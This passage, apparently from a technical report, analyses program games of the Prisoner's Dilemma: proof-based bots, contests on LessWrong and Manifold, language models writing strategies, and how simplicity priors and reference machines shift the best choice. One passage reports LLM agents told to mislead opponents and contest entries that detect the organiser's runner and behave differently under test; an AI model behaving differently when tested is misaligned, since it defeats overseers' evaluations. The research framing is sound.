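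Filan and Oesterheld discussed a program that first searches for a proof that its counterpart will cooperate if the program defects. If it finds one, it defects. Otherwise, it follows the usual proof-based rule. If that rule is FairBot's, the program never cooperates, because any proof that the counterpart cooperates is also, with one trivial step added, a proof that the counterpart cooperates if the program defects. The first search therefore succeeds whenever the second would (own calculation).

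Another fallback might avoid that, but Oesterheld pointed out a second difficulty. To predict that the program will cooperate, a counterpart has to prove that the program's first search fails. This amounts to proving that the formal system is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. A FairBot that searches in the same system would therefore defect.

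Duclaux and colleagues found a similar surprise in a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the counterpart's defection. Given a long enough search, DIMCID defects against every program, including CooperateBot, with which Critch, Dennis and Russell had claimed it cooperates. If there were a proof that DIMCID defects, the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, the counterpart defects" would follow trivially, so DIMCID would find a proof of it and defect. By Löb's theorem, a proof that DIMCID defects therefore exists, so it defects regardless of the counterpart's code.

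### Why no program is best against everything

For any program X, there is a counterpart that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. X earns at most 1 against it, while any other program can earn 5. Barasz and colleagues use this example to show that no program earns the highest available payoff against every counterpart.

The opposite example is ServantOfX, a program that cooperates with X and defects against everyone else. Against ServantOfX, X earns 5 by defecting, while any other program earns at most 1. Let s be ServantOfX's share of the total weight. If X defects against ServantOfX, it earns at least 5s on average, and any other program earns at most s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s, so X is optimal if s > 5/9. An unexploitable X needs only s > 1/2, because it earns at least 1 against every other counterpart. An X that cooperates with ServantOfX needs s > 5/7 (own calculation).

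So a suitable prior can make almost any program optimal, including silly ones. A simplicity prior usually gives the servants little weight, though. ServantOfX has to contain the text of X plus the comparison code, so it is longer than X unless the language has a short name for X. The program that defects only against X is about as long as ServantOfX. If these two programs have the same weight and X defects against both, X earns 5 + 1 = 6. Any other program that defects against both earns 1 + 5 = 6, so X has no advantage over it (own calculation).

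Barasz and colleagues use the term "modal agents", after the modal logic that describes them, for programs that cannot read a counterpart's text and can only prove things about its behaviour. One might hope for a clear winner among these programs. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot is not, because it can treat two differently written programs differently even if they always behave the same way.

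Excluding text-readers does not produce a winner. Barasz and colleagues show that if two modal agents behave differently towards any modal agent, then some third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Arbital's *Modal combat*, an online explanation of this work, claims that PrudentBot dominates FairBot. That holds against the four or five programs usually discussed, but not against every modal agent. Against a proof-based version of second-order CooperateBot, which is also a modal agent, FairBot earns 3 and PrudentBot earns 1.

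Barasz and colleagues describe two further obstacles. One involves JustBot, which cooperates with any program that it can prove cooperates with FairBot. JustBot treats every modal agent as FairBot would, so no modal agent can exploit it. But a non-modal program that cooperates only with the exact text of FairBot earns 5 against JustBot, because JustBot cooperates and the program defects. Limiting the choice to modal agents therefore rules out some of the best replies.

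The other obstacle is a family of slow cooperators called WaitFairBot, one for each number K. WaitFairBot cooperates with programs whose cooperation it can prove, but it uses a formal system K steps stronger than Peano Arithmetic, where each step adds the axiom that the previous system is consistent. Its rule also includes a true statement that can be proved only in a system one step stronger than that. PrudentBot searches for a proof in Peano Arithmetic that WaitFairBot will cooperate, never finds one, and both programs defect, while CooperateBot earns 3. Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails in the same way once K is large enough, but they only outline the proof.

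Modal agents also cannot make the best reply to both FairBot and the swapped version, which cooperates only if it proves defection. The best reply is to cooperate provably with FairBot, for 3, and to defect provably against the swapped version, for 5. An inconsistent system proves everything, so if Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, all of a modal agent's proof searches would succeed and it would make the same move against every counterpart. Peano Arithmetic can prove this. If it also proved that the agent makes different moves against the two programs, it would have proved its own consistency, which is impossible. CooperateBot earns the 3 from FairBot, and DefectBot earns the 5 from the swapped version. Which payoff is worth more depends on the weights of the two counterparts.

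According to Arbital, a program should ideally be unexploitable, cooperate wherever mutual cooperation is possible, and exploit wherever exploitation is possible. The first two goals conflict when the opponent is TrollBot, because an unexploitable program must defect against DefectBot, and TrollBot defects against programs that do so. A later commenter on the page doubts that any deeply useful notion of optimality exists for modal agents.

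Most of these results concern programs that do well against every counterpart. Expected payoff under a stated prior is a more modest standard, and the obstacles don't rule it out. It ranks any two programs, and a designer can weight the loss from playing TrollBot by TrollBot's probability. Even then, there may be no single best program. A longer program can often handle one more counterpart correctly, with a smaller gain each time, so the designer may have to settle for one whose expected payoff is close to the limit.

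### When proofs run out of room

The calculations so far assume that every proof search that should succeed does succeed. Real programs have to stop searching at some proof length, and this limit affects PrudentBot more than FairBot. Before cooperating with FairBot, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects there only because its search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails, and showing that a search failed can require a proof longer than that search's limit.

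Duclaux and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Finding a proof would make the proved statement false, which can't happen in a sound system, so the search fails and the program defects. "This program defects" is therefore true but has no proof of k symbols or fewer. So when a search limited to k symbols fails, proving what the program then does may take more than k symbols.

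This leaves PrudentBot's results uncertain. When PrudentBot and FairBot have the same length limit, Duclaux and colleagues find that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself if short enough proofs of failed searches exist, and otherwise ends up in mutual defection with both. The outcome depends on an open problem about how long a system's proofs of its own limited consistency must be. When searches are unlimited, PrudentBot avoids the problem by using a stronger formal system for its second proof, but when they are limited, only a larger limit could help.

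In the unfavourable case, PrudentBot earns 1 instead of 3 against FairBot and against itself. Its lead of 2f + 2p over DefectBot disappears, and both average exactly 2.96 under the toy weights. Without the constant programs, PrudentBot's average falls to 1.00 and FairBot's to 2.90 (own calculation). LaVictoire's advice that one could do worse than a finite PrudentBot still holds in that case, but DefectBot gets the same result with far less code.

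### When reading the counterpart is not free

Proof searches also use computing time, which the payoffs so far don't include. Suppose a program loses ε points for each layer of proof search. CooperateBot and DefectBot lose nothing, FairBot loses ε, and PrudentBot loses 2ε because its second proof is about the result of another search.

Under the toy weights, PrudentBot leads DefectBot by only 34/1,045 of a point, so DefectBot overtakes it once ε exceeds about 0.016. More generally, PrudentBot beats DefectBot only if FairBot and PrudentBot's combined share of the weight exceeds ε. Without the constant programs, a program gains more from reading code, and FairBot stays ahead of CooperateBot until ε reaches 1/7 (own calculation).

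A forum analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma with costs to modelling covers the case where both players know about the fee and choose accordingly. The best reply to FairBot is CooperateBot, which gets the same 3 points without the fee. The best reply to CooperateBot is DefectBot, which is also the best reply to itself. Among CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot, the only equilibrium in which each player submits one fixed program is a pair of DefectBots. Any fee, however small, breaks the equilibrium between two FairBots.

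Players can still cooperate in an equilibrium where both choose at random among CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player chooses CooperateBot with probability ε/2, PrudentBot with probability ε/3 and FairBot otherwise. CooperateBot avoids the fee but earns 0 against PrudentBot, which pays an extra fee but earns 5 against CooperateBot. At these probabilities, all three programs earn an average of 3 − ε. With a fee of 0.03, the mixture is 1.5% CooperateBot, 1% PrudentBot and 97.5% FairBot, and each player earns 2.97 (own calculation).

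No other modal agent does better against this mixture. PrudentBot gets the highest possible payoff from each of the three programs before fees, so a program with two or more layers of search cannot beat it. A program with no search is either CooperateBot or DefectBot. A program with one layer could gain only by cooperating with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot, and the forum analysis shows that this takes more than one layer.

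The same analysis simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. When the fee was small, nearly all populations that started with all four programs went through repeating cycles and consisted mostly of FairBots. CooperateBots slowly spread because they paid no fee, PrudentBots then spread by exploiting them, and FairBots replaced the PrudentBots once there was little left to exploit. Nobody has proved that these cycles must occur. A population almost entirely of DefectBots is also stable, because the few conditional cooperators in it meet each other too rarely to earn back the fee.

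## Checking the answer against enumerated and real programs

The ranking that put PrudentBot first is based on five well-known programs and on lengths invented for the toy code. A designer can test it by listing every program up to some size and running them against each other, or by looking at programs that people and language models have submitted to contests. These populations differ most from the one in the toy code in how many unconditional cooperators they contain, and the case for exploiting CooperateBot depends on that number.

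### Playing every small machine against every other

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The best performer was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, in *Games between Programs* (June 2026), calls it unscientific to look only at the programs people happened to send in. He instead listed every program of a given size and played them all against one another.

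His programs cannot read code. They play the same opponent many times and respond to its past moves, so his results don't show which program wins a one-shot program game, but they do show how much a program's ranking can depend on the population it plays against.

Most of his programs are finite state machines. Each machine has a few internal states, and each state has a move and two transitions, one for when the opponent cooperates and one for when it defects. There are (2s²)^s possible machines with s states, which gives 64 for two states and 5,832 for three. Many of these behave identically, and Wolfram counts 22 distinct two-state machines and 956 three-state ones.

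In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two-state machine with the best average against all 22 is grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent first defects and then defects forever. Tit-for-tat ranks much lower. Grim trigger leads only from about the 13th round. Before that, a machine with a constant average of −1 does better, and unconditional defection earns exactly that average (own calculation). Among three-state machines, the final order emerges only after more than 500 rounds.

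Wolfram's averages are negative because his payoffs work like prison sentences. They fit a scale of 0 for defecting on a cooperator, −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection and −3 for cooperating with a defector. On that scale grim trigger averages −19/22, or −0.864 (own calculation), matching the −0.86 he gives as its limit. The table shows the best average he found for each pairing of sizes.

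| Player's size | Opponents | Best average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 states | all 2-state machines | −0.866 (grim trigger) |
| 3 states | all 3-state machines | −0.885 |
| 2 states | all 3-state machines | −0.97 (grim trigger) |
| 3 states | all 2-state machines | −0.80 |
| 4 states | all 2-state machines | −0.77 |
| 10 states | all 2-state machines | −0.73 |

There are far too many 10-state machines to list, so the one here came from 1,000 rounds of random mutation, and a better one may exist. The best four-state machine plays differently from the best three-state machine against only two of the 22 opponents. The gains shrink as the programs grow, which is consistent with the payoff calculations.

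Wolfram also tried cellular automata, rows of cells that a fixed rule updates step by step. The opponent's past moves form the starting row, the rule runs for as many steps as there are past moves, and the last cell gives the next move. Of the 16 simplest rules, the best in the Prisoner's Dilemma averages −1 against the others and behaves fairly simply. He then played 19,683 more complicated rules against those 16 and measured how much the record of each rule's play could be compressed. Rules with high payoffs tended to behave simply. There was no strong link between payoff and simplicity among three-state machines playing matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the moves to match and the other wants them to differ.

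All 19,683 rules take equally long to write down, so a simplicity prior based on program length would not favour the ones with simple behaviour.

### Counting descriptions instead of behaviours

Wolfram gives each distinct machine the same weight. In his discussion of matching pennies, he notes that including equivalent machines would "slightly change the weighting" of his averages, but he leaves them out because he is interested in strategies rather than machines. A simplicity prior instead weights descriptions.

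The two-state machines are few enough to count by hand (own calculation). Of the 64 machines, 16 cooperate in both states. Another 4 start in a cooperating state whose transitions both lead back to it. These 20 all behave like CooperateBot, and another 20 behave like DefectBot for the same reasons, with the actions swapped. The remaining 24 each behave differently from every other machine.

That makes 26 behaviours, or 22 if machines that differ only in their opening move count as one. The same rule reduces the 1,054 three-state behaviours to 956, so this is evidently how Wolfram counted. Apart from the two constant programs, each two-state machine chooses its next move from the two players' last moves alone. The list therefore contains every deterministic strategy that looks back one round.

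The next table gives the long-run average score per round with this report's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When two machines differ only in their opening move and the choice between them affects a score, the first column lists the one that opens by cooperating (own calculation).

| Strategy | Each of the 22 machines once | Each of the 64 drawings once |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 3.27 | 2.50 |
| Always defect | 3.00 | 3.00 |
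| Tit-for-tat | 2.47 | 2.17 |

Counting each drawing separately moves unconditional defection ahead of grim trigger. Grim trigger earns 3 a round from CooperateBot and a defector earns 5, so each copy of CooperateBot puts grim trigger 2 points behind. Grim trigger is 8 points ahead in total against the other machines, so it loses its lead once CooperateBot counts more than four times as much as each of them. Among the 64 drawings, CooperateBot counts 20 times as much. Including one-state machines would widen the gap, because they are shorter still and can only be CooperateBot or DefectBot.

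In both the toy code and a simplicity-weighted version of Wolfram's tournament, exploiting unconditional cooperators gains more than anything else, but the way to do it differs. PrudentBot can read its counterpart's code and treat CooperateBot and FairBot differently. A player who sees only past moves has to defect to find out whether the opponent retaliates, and a single defection against grim trigger ends cooperation for good.

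### The 2013 contest on LessWrong

Few people would enter 20 copies of CooperateBot in a contest. In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a contest on the forum LessWrong with rules close to those of the program game. Each entrant submitted one function, written in the programming language Scheme, that received the opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C or D. Every program played every other program once, and the highest total score won half a bitcoin.

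A program that crashed or ran out of time received the payoff for cooperating, and its opponent received the payoff for facing a defector. This rule is harsher than counting the program as a defector, and Mennen chose it so that nobody would gain by failing to halt.

There were 21 entries. Margaret Sy's won with 39 points, and the next two scored 38 and 36. All three ignored the opponent's code and chose at random, and Sy's defected about 80% of the time. Choosing at random did well partly because several opponents decided what to do by running the other program, and a random program may cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real round. Some programs failed for other reasons, such as one that crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used Scheme's command for running code.

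Luck also had a large effect on the scores. Three identical CooperateBots scored 24, 26 and 28. A participant later reran the whole contest 100 times and averaged the scores. Sy's program fell to third with 34.95, and the other two random programs fell to sixth and seventh. The new leader, with 37.08, cooperated with CooperateBot and otherwise waited nine seconds before defecting, so that any opponent that ran it twice would exceed the time limit. The second-place program, with 36.15, was meant to mimic its opponents but in practice defected against all of them.

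Near-unconditional defection therefore did best on average, which fits the toy code, where DefectBot trails PrudentBot by only 0.03 points a game. Participants explained the result by saying that the entrants who put in the most work had prepared for other sophisticated programs and handled the simple ones badly, which the toy code doesn't capture.

Mennen's announcement used second-order CooperateBot as the example of a valid entry. One participant then said publicly that he had submitted such a program, but his actual entry defected against exactly the programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. The toy code leaves out swapped programs like this one because hardly any author would want to write one, though this participant did so as part of a bluff.

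### The 240-character contest

A later contest on the betting site Manifold, *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, limited program length directly, to 240 characters of JavaScript, and people bet on which program would win. Each program could read its own code and its opponent's, run other programs, and see the history of the match, which lasted a random number of games between 1 and 100. Mutual cooperation earned each player 2 points and mutual defection 1, while defecting against a cooperator earned 3 and left the cooperator with 0.

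People submitted 62 programs. The organiser, Isaac King, removed eight before the start, mostly for tampering with shared variables, and twelve more during play, mostly for syntax errors. The remaining 42 each played one match against every program, including themselves, and scored their average per game in each match. If they had all cooperated, each would have scored 84.

| Program | Score | Per game (own calculation) |
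|---|---|---|
| Winner, by a user called Multicore | 85.5 | 2.03 |
| Second place | 80.0 | 1.91 |
| Third place, by Filan | 76.7 | 1.83 |
| Tit-for-tat (10th) | 66.2 | 1.58 |
| DefectBot (26th) | 57.0 | 1.36 |
| CooperateBot (last) | 42.3 | 1.01 |

The winning program checks roughly what Oesterheld thinks PrudentBot should check, which is whether the opponent would go on cooperating with a defector. It simulates what the opponent will do now, and what it will do in the next two games if the program defects twice in a row. If the opponent would cooperate now and then defect both times, the program plays tit-for-tat. Otherwise it defects. In terms of the earlier table of reactions, it cooperates with mirrors and defects against everything else. Multicore also rebuilt the function that runs other programs instead of using King's, because some entries could detect King's version and behave differently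 under test.

Part of the winner's score came from helpers. The contest gave every program an identification number, so an entrant could write a program that cooperated only with, say, number 50. Such a program, a ServantOfX, can be very short because a number is enough to identify X. Four programs helped the winner without any arrangement by Multicore, and one entrant had written three of them to profit from betting on the winner. Removing the helpers' points does not change the order of the top five. Filan later regretted not using his spare entries as helpers.

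Filan recalled that many entrants searched the opponent's code for a string that would mean cooperation if it stood alone. One public entry cooperated if the opponent's code contained the text "r = 1". Such tests don't show what the program will do, but Filan thought they could be better than nothing for an author limited to 240 characters.

### Language models as authors

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write the programs. They first tested whether the models could read strategies. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, averaging 76 lines, from a public library and asked each model whether a given program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. To keep models from recognising strategies by name, they also tested versions with the class names replaced and versions with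 every name scrambled. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with class names replaced and 84% with every name scrambled. A weaker model, Mistral Small, was right 40% of the time when it answered immediately and 80% when it reasoned first. Programs that used randomness were harder to classify than deterministic ones.

These are 2025 models, and newer ones may read code better, but under the toy weights even a small error rate matters. Suppose a program uses a model to spot conditional cooperators, and the model sometimes mistakes a constant program for one. The program loses 2 points for each such mistake against CooperateBot and 1 against DefectBot. Even if the model never errs on FairBot or PrudentBot, the program falls behind DefectBot once the model misreads more than about 2.2% of constant programs (own calculation). The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since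 a one-line constant program must be much easier to read than a typical strategy in the test.

In the main experiment, pairs of agents running on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs for a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each pair played ten matches in a row, and between matches the agents could rewrite their programs after seeing the opponent's last program and all earlier results. The researchers repeated every pairing ten times. They told some agents simply to maximize their score, others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and others to mislead the opponent where that would help.

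Programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first match. After that they relied more on the history of play, and their code became steadily simpler as agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat. In a second game, where players move around a grid collecting coins, the code became more complicated. The deceptive agents attempted the most exploitation but did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated how a mixed population would change if the types that earned more became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. In the coin game, the plain score-maximizers took over from every starting point.

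The first match most resembles a designer's problem, because the agents had not yet seen any opposing code. In every later match they were responding to a known opponent, and more than 90% of their programs reacted to the opponent's previous one. The training method in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* goes further in this direction, since a model repeatedly rewrites its program as a best response to code it can see. The method also runs unit tests on each draft, which probably removes most of the kind of broken programs that people submit to contests.

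Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner caution that their models may have learned tit-for-tat from the large literature on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Programs written by different models could therefore resemble one another for reasons unrelated to length.

### How far these populations resemble a length-weighted draw

The share of programs that always cooperate is the easiest number to compare, because it decides whether PrudentBot's habit of exploiting them pays.

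| Population | Unconditional cooperators | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Toy code | 512 of 1,045 units | 49% |
| Wolfram's two-state machines, by drawing | 20 of 64 | 31% |
| Wolfram's two-state machines, by behaviour | 1 of 22 | 5% |
| LessWrong contest, 2013 | 3 of 21 | 14% |
| Manifold contest | 2 of 42 | 5% |

Only the populations weighted by description length come close to the toy code, and the human contests fall well short of it. People do favor short programs somewhat. Three of the 21 entrants in 2013 submitted one of the shortest programs possible, and at least four more submitted a random choice that ignored the opponent's code. But the penalty for length is far weaker than a halving with every bit. The winning program on Manifold used almost all of the 240 characters allowed, while CooperateBot ("r = 1;") takes six. Even at one bit per character, a length prior would make the winner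 more than 2^200 times rarer than CooperateBot, but the Manifold contest had two CooperateBots and one copy of the winner.

The toy code also has no random programs, which were the most successful group in the original 2013 results. In a language that supplies random numbers, a program that tosses a coin is only slightly longer than one that always makes the same move. Adding coin-tossers doesn't change the gaps between PrudentBot, FairBot and DefectBot, because all three defect against them and earn 3 on average. PrudentBot and FairBot defect because they can't prove that a coin-tosser will cooperate, and DefectBot always defects. CooperateBot earns only 1.5 on average against coin-tossers, so it falls further behind (own calculation).

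A designer who expects to face a human or a language model should therefore lower CooperateBot's weight by a factor of three to ten from the toy value. Exploiting CooperateBot is still worthwhile unless another program punishes the exploiter. In the 2013 contest, the program announced as a punisher actually rewarded exploiters, and there were three CooperateBots to exploit.

### When CooperateBot might be a test

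Oesterheld gave Filan a reason to treat the same text differently depending on where it came from. If a program meets mostly objects that nobody made for strategic purposes, a CooperateBot is like a rock with "cooperate" written on it, and there is no reason to cooperate with it. If the author is someone who knows the literature on program games, a CooperateBot should arouse suspicion. Oesterheld described a way of choosing programs in which an expert would sometimes submit one deliberately:

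1. Rung 0 is CooperateBot.
2. Every higher rung runs your program on the text of the rung below it and makes the move your program makes there. Rung 1 is therefore second-order CooperateBot.
3. Before the game, the author picks a rung at random and submits that program.

These are the pseudo tit-for-tat programs from the forum thread, except that the author picks the level at random before the program runs. The simulations always end, because each one goes down a level and level 0 simulates nothing. The simulation-based programs described earlier make their random choice while running.

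Your program reads the same text of CooperateBot whether it is playing the real game or being tested by rung 1, so it has to make the same move in both cases. Suppose rung 0 has a probability of 10% and every rung is 90% as likely as the one below it, which gives rung 1 a probability of 9%. Defecting against rung 0 gains 2 points 10% of the time. But rung 1 then defects, and a program that still cooperates with it earns 0 instead of 3, losing 3 points 9% of the time. The expected loss of 0.27 points is larger than the expected gain of 0.20, so it is better to cooperate. In general, cooperating with every rung is the best reply if each rung is at least two-thirds as likely as the one below it (own calculation).

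That result assumes the hierarchy is the only source of CooperateBots. Let h be the weight of authors who use a hierarchy and c the weight of CooperateBots from other sources, such as beginners and rocks. The strongest rival to full cooperation is the program suggested in the forum thread, which defects only against rung 0. If each rung is 10% less likely than the one below, full cooperation beats this rival only if h is at least about 29 times c. No fixed ratio between successive rungs lowers that requirement below 24 times c (own calculation).

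The threshold is far lower for a designer choosing only between FairBot and PrudentBot. FairBot cooperates with every rung and earns 3. PrudentBot earns 5 from rung 0 but only 1 from every other rung. FairBot does better once h exceeds 1.25c (own calculation). Oesterheld's hierarchy is therefore a good reason to prefer FairBot to PrudentBot against experts. It is a much weaker reason to cooperate with CooperateBot if the designer can recognise the rungs and write special rules for them.

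Filan objected that most things in the world are not agents, so a program that treats every CooperateBot as a possible test would waste many opportunities. Filan also argued that "did anybody design this?" is not quite the right question, because even a water bottle has a designer who thought about how people would use it. Oesterheld answered that the program should consider whether anyone has a reason to simulate its behaviour towards the bottle and act on the result. Nobody has such a reason with a bottle, but someone quite likely does when an expert has submitted the CooperateBot.

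Filan also doubted that a program should make this judgement itself. Two authors could write the check differently, and one of them could get it wrong. Extra code also makes it harder to prove things about a program, which is a serious drawback among programs that search for proofs.

The two largely agreed about actual contests. Oesterheld would mostly try to exploit CooperateBots there, because many entrants have thought about the problem for ten minutes or misunderstood it. He guessed offhand that perhaps 30% of entries don't do anything useful, such as a program that only checks whether the opponent's code contains a particular string. King removed 20 of the 62 entries on Manifold, or 32%, but the similarity is a coincidence, because King removed programs that crashed or broke the rules, while Oesterheld was thinking mainly of programs that run and achieve nothing.

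In a repeated game, a player can test an opponent by defecting and watching the response. Oesterheld would always defect against the bottle and play tit-for-tat against a strategic opponent. In uncertain cases, he might defect once around round 20 to see what happens. Filan suggested defecting at random and being a little more forgiving, in case the opponent is running the same test. A one-shot program game has only one real move, so a test has to take place inside a simulation, as it did in Multicore's program.

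### Mixing a simplicity prior with a model of the author

Oesterheld's distinction fits into the expected-payoff calculation without any new machinery. Let a be the probability that the counterpart's author expected other programs to read it. The weight of each possible counterpart B is then

w(B) = (1 − a) · simple(B) + a · author(B)

where simple(B) is B's share under the simplicity prior and author(B) is the chance that an author of the expected kind would submit it. The designer submits the program with the highest expected payoff under w, exactly as before. Keeping a below 1 gives some weight to programs that no model of authors includes.

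For an object or a natural process, a is close to 0. The weights stay close to those of the toy code, so PrudentBot remains the better choice.

For an entrant in an open contest, a is close to 1, and contest records are the best available source for author(B). They suggest that between 5% and 14% of entries are CooperateBots and that programs which punish exploiters are rare. PrudentBot's policy of exploiting CooperateBot is therefore still worthwhile. Proof search may not be the best way to do this, though, since the winner on Manifold did it by simulation in 240 characters.

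The answer can change when experts submit the programs. Suppose a is 95%, and experts submit CooperateBot only as part of a hierarchy like the one above. The simplicity prior then contributes CooperateBots with a total weight of about 2.5%. FairBot beats PrudentBot if more than about 3% of experts use a hierarchy. Against the rival that recognises the rungs and defects only against CooperateBot, cooperating with everything is better only if more than about 73% of experts use one (own calculation). Nobody has surveyed what experts would submit, but it seems plausible that 3% would use a hierarchy and unlikely that 73% would.

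The designer should usually settle *a* before submitting, using what they know about the setting, and write a single policy. Having the program estimate *a* at run time makes sense only if the game reliably reports who wrote the counterpart, a variant of the contest that Oesterheld imagined. Guessing from the code brings back Filan's problem of checks that disagree. Authors' announcements are poor evidence too. In 2013, an entrant promised to reward cooperation with CooperateBot but did not do so.

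## How far the answer depends on the reference machine

For counterparts that nobody designed, the weights come almost entirely from program length, which depends on the reference machine. Changing the machine changes how many bits it takes to describe each submitted program, and therefore how often the designer expects to meet it. What two programs do when they meet stays the same, because the rules of the game fix the language in which players submit them.

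### The invariance theorem

Take two universal machines, U and V, and let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints the text x on U. There are constants c1 and c2 such that, for every x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c1

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c2

The upper line holds because putting an interpreter for V that runs on U in front of the shortest V-program for x gives a program that prints x on U. The constant c1 is the length of that interpreter, and c2 is the length of an interpreter for U that runs on V. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov, Chaitin and Solomonoff found this theorem independently in the 1960s. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, states it separately for each direction, which is useful here because the two constants can be very different. Under the Solomonoff prior, a text's weight on V is likewise between 2^−c2 and 2^c1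 times its weight on U.

The theorem needs a machine that can run another machine's programs unchanged once it has read an interpreter for them. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* describes a universal machine that can't do this because it takes programs in unary, as a row of ones. A 20-bit program can be about a million digits long in unary, so no fixed constant bounds the difference in length.

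### When a new machine can reverse a choice

Suppose counterpart A favours one submission, counterpart B favours another, and A's shortest description on U is k bits shorter than B's. Moving to V lengthens A's description by at most c2 bits and shortens B's by at most c1. A's description is therefore at least k − c1 − c2 bits shorter than B's on V, so it remains the shorter one if k exceeds c1 + c2 (own calculation).

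The same test works for more than two counterparts. One submission stays ahead of another on V if its total gains over the other, with each gain multiplied by the counterpart's weight, are more than 2^(c1 + c2) times its total losses, weighted the same way.

In the toy code, PrudentBot leads FairBot as long as CooperateBot has more prior weight than second-order CooperateBot. CooperateBot takes 3 bits and second-order CooperateBot takes 10, so the difference k is 7 bits, and PrudentBot is sure to stay ahead only if c1 + c2 is at most 6 bits.

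Constants between real languages are much larger than that. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* quotes Kolmogorov's guess that "reasonable" choices would give estimates differing by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) notes that the constant's size is in general unknown. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) warns that it can be arbitrarily large in practice and matters most for short strings. The warning applies to CooperateBot, which is about as short as a program can be.

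Failing the test does not necessarily reverse the order. FairBot would overtake PrudentBot only in a language that describes second-order CooperateBot more briefly than CooperateBot. Second-order CooperateBot checks how its counterpart treats CooperateBot, so in most languages its text contains CooperateBot's text and more. PrudentBot's lead over FairBot therefore probably holds in any language that people use, although the theorem cannot guarantee it.

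PrudentBot's lead over DefectBot is more fragile. None of the five programs gives DefectBot more points than it gives PrudentBot, so reweighting those five can't reverse the order. But a prior over all programs also includes each program's opposite, which works out what the original would do against the submission and makes the other move. PrudentBot earns 2 points more than DefectBot from FairBot, but 4 points fewer from FairBot's opposite, which defects against PrudentBot and cooperates with DefectBot. The same is true of PrudentBot and its opposite, and the other three opposites give both submissions the same score. PrudentBot therefore beats DefectBot only if describing an opposite takes more than one extra bit (own calculation). It probably does, because FairBot's opposite has to contain FairBot's text and a command to run it. But the theorem allows a change of reference machine to shift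 description lengths by hundreds of bits, which could reverse the order.

### A machine that favours any chosen program

A large enough constant can make almost any submission the best one. Take any program X that defects against ServantOfX, the program that cooperates only with X. Then define a new machine V that reads its input as follows:

- If the input begins with 0 or 10, V prints the text of ServantOfX.
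- If the input begins with 11, V runs the old machine U on whatever comes next.

V is still universal, because after reading 11 it can do everything U can do, and it lengthens every other program by at most 2 bits. But ServantOfX now has a weight of at least 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, which is above the 5/9 that makes X optimal. X earns at least 3.75 points on average, while any other program earns at most 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 5 = 2 points. The construction also works if X cooperates with its servant. CooperateBot, for example, would earn at least 2.25 points (own calculation).

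Müller uses a simpler machine of this kind to show how much the choice of reference machine can matter. If its input begins with 0, the machine prints one particular string of a million random bits. Otherwise, it drops the leading 1 and runs an ordinary machine. This raises the string's probability from about 2^−1,000,000 to more than 1/2. If the machine printed ServantOfX instead, it would make any unexploitable X optimal, because such an X needs only half of the weight to be on ServantOfX (own calculation).

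In both cases one constant is tiny and the other is large. The rigged machine needs only a bit or two to run the old machine's programs, while the old machine needs a full description of the favoured text to imitate the rigged one.

### Bad universal priors

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove similar results for AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. At each step, AIXI chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It does not know which environment it is in, so it gives a positive weight to every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. The weights come from a universal machine, and Leike and Hutter ask how much AIXI's behaviour depends on them.

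For any agent that cares only about its first m steps, their "indifference prior" is a universal prior under which every policy is optimal, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. The reference machine that defines this prior reads the first m bits of each program as a mask and flips the agent's action wherever the mask has a 1. All masks are equally likely, so no sequence of actions has a higher expected reward than any other. A designer playing the Prisoner's Dilemma would not be indifferent if the counterpart's move did not depend on the submission, because DefectBot would then be the best choice.

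Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior" is closer to the machine that favours X. Given any computable policy, any universal prior and any ε greater than 0, they construct another universal prior. Under the new prior, the policy's next action is the only optimal one after any history in which the agent has followed the policy, as long as the policy's expected future reward under the original prior is greater than ε. The new prior puts half of its weight on an environment that behaves like the original mixture until the agent departs from the policy, then gives zero reward forever. An agent that follows the policy never sees evidence against this environment, because the environment and the original mixture assign the same probabilities to everything the agent observes.

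Several other results follow:

- For any computable policy and any ε > 0, there is a universal prior under which AIXI earns within ε of what that policy earns in every environment.
- If the agent has a finite lifetime, then for every policy, computable or not, there is a universal prior that makes it the only optimal one while the agent follows it.
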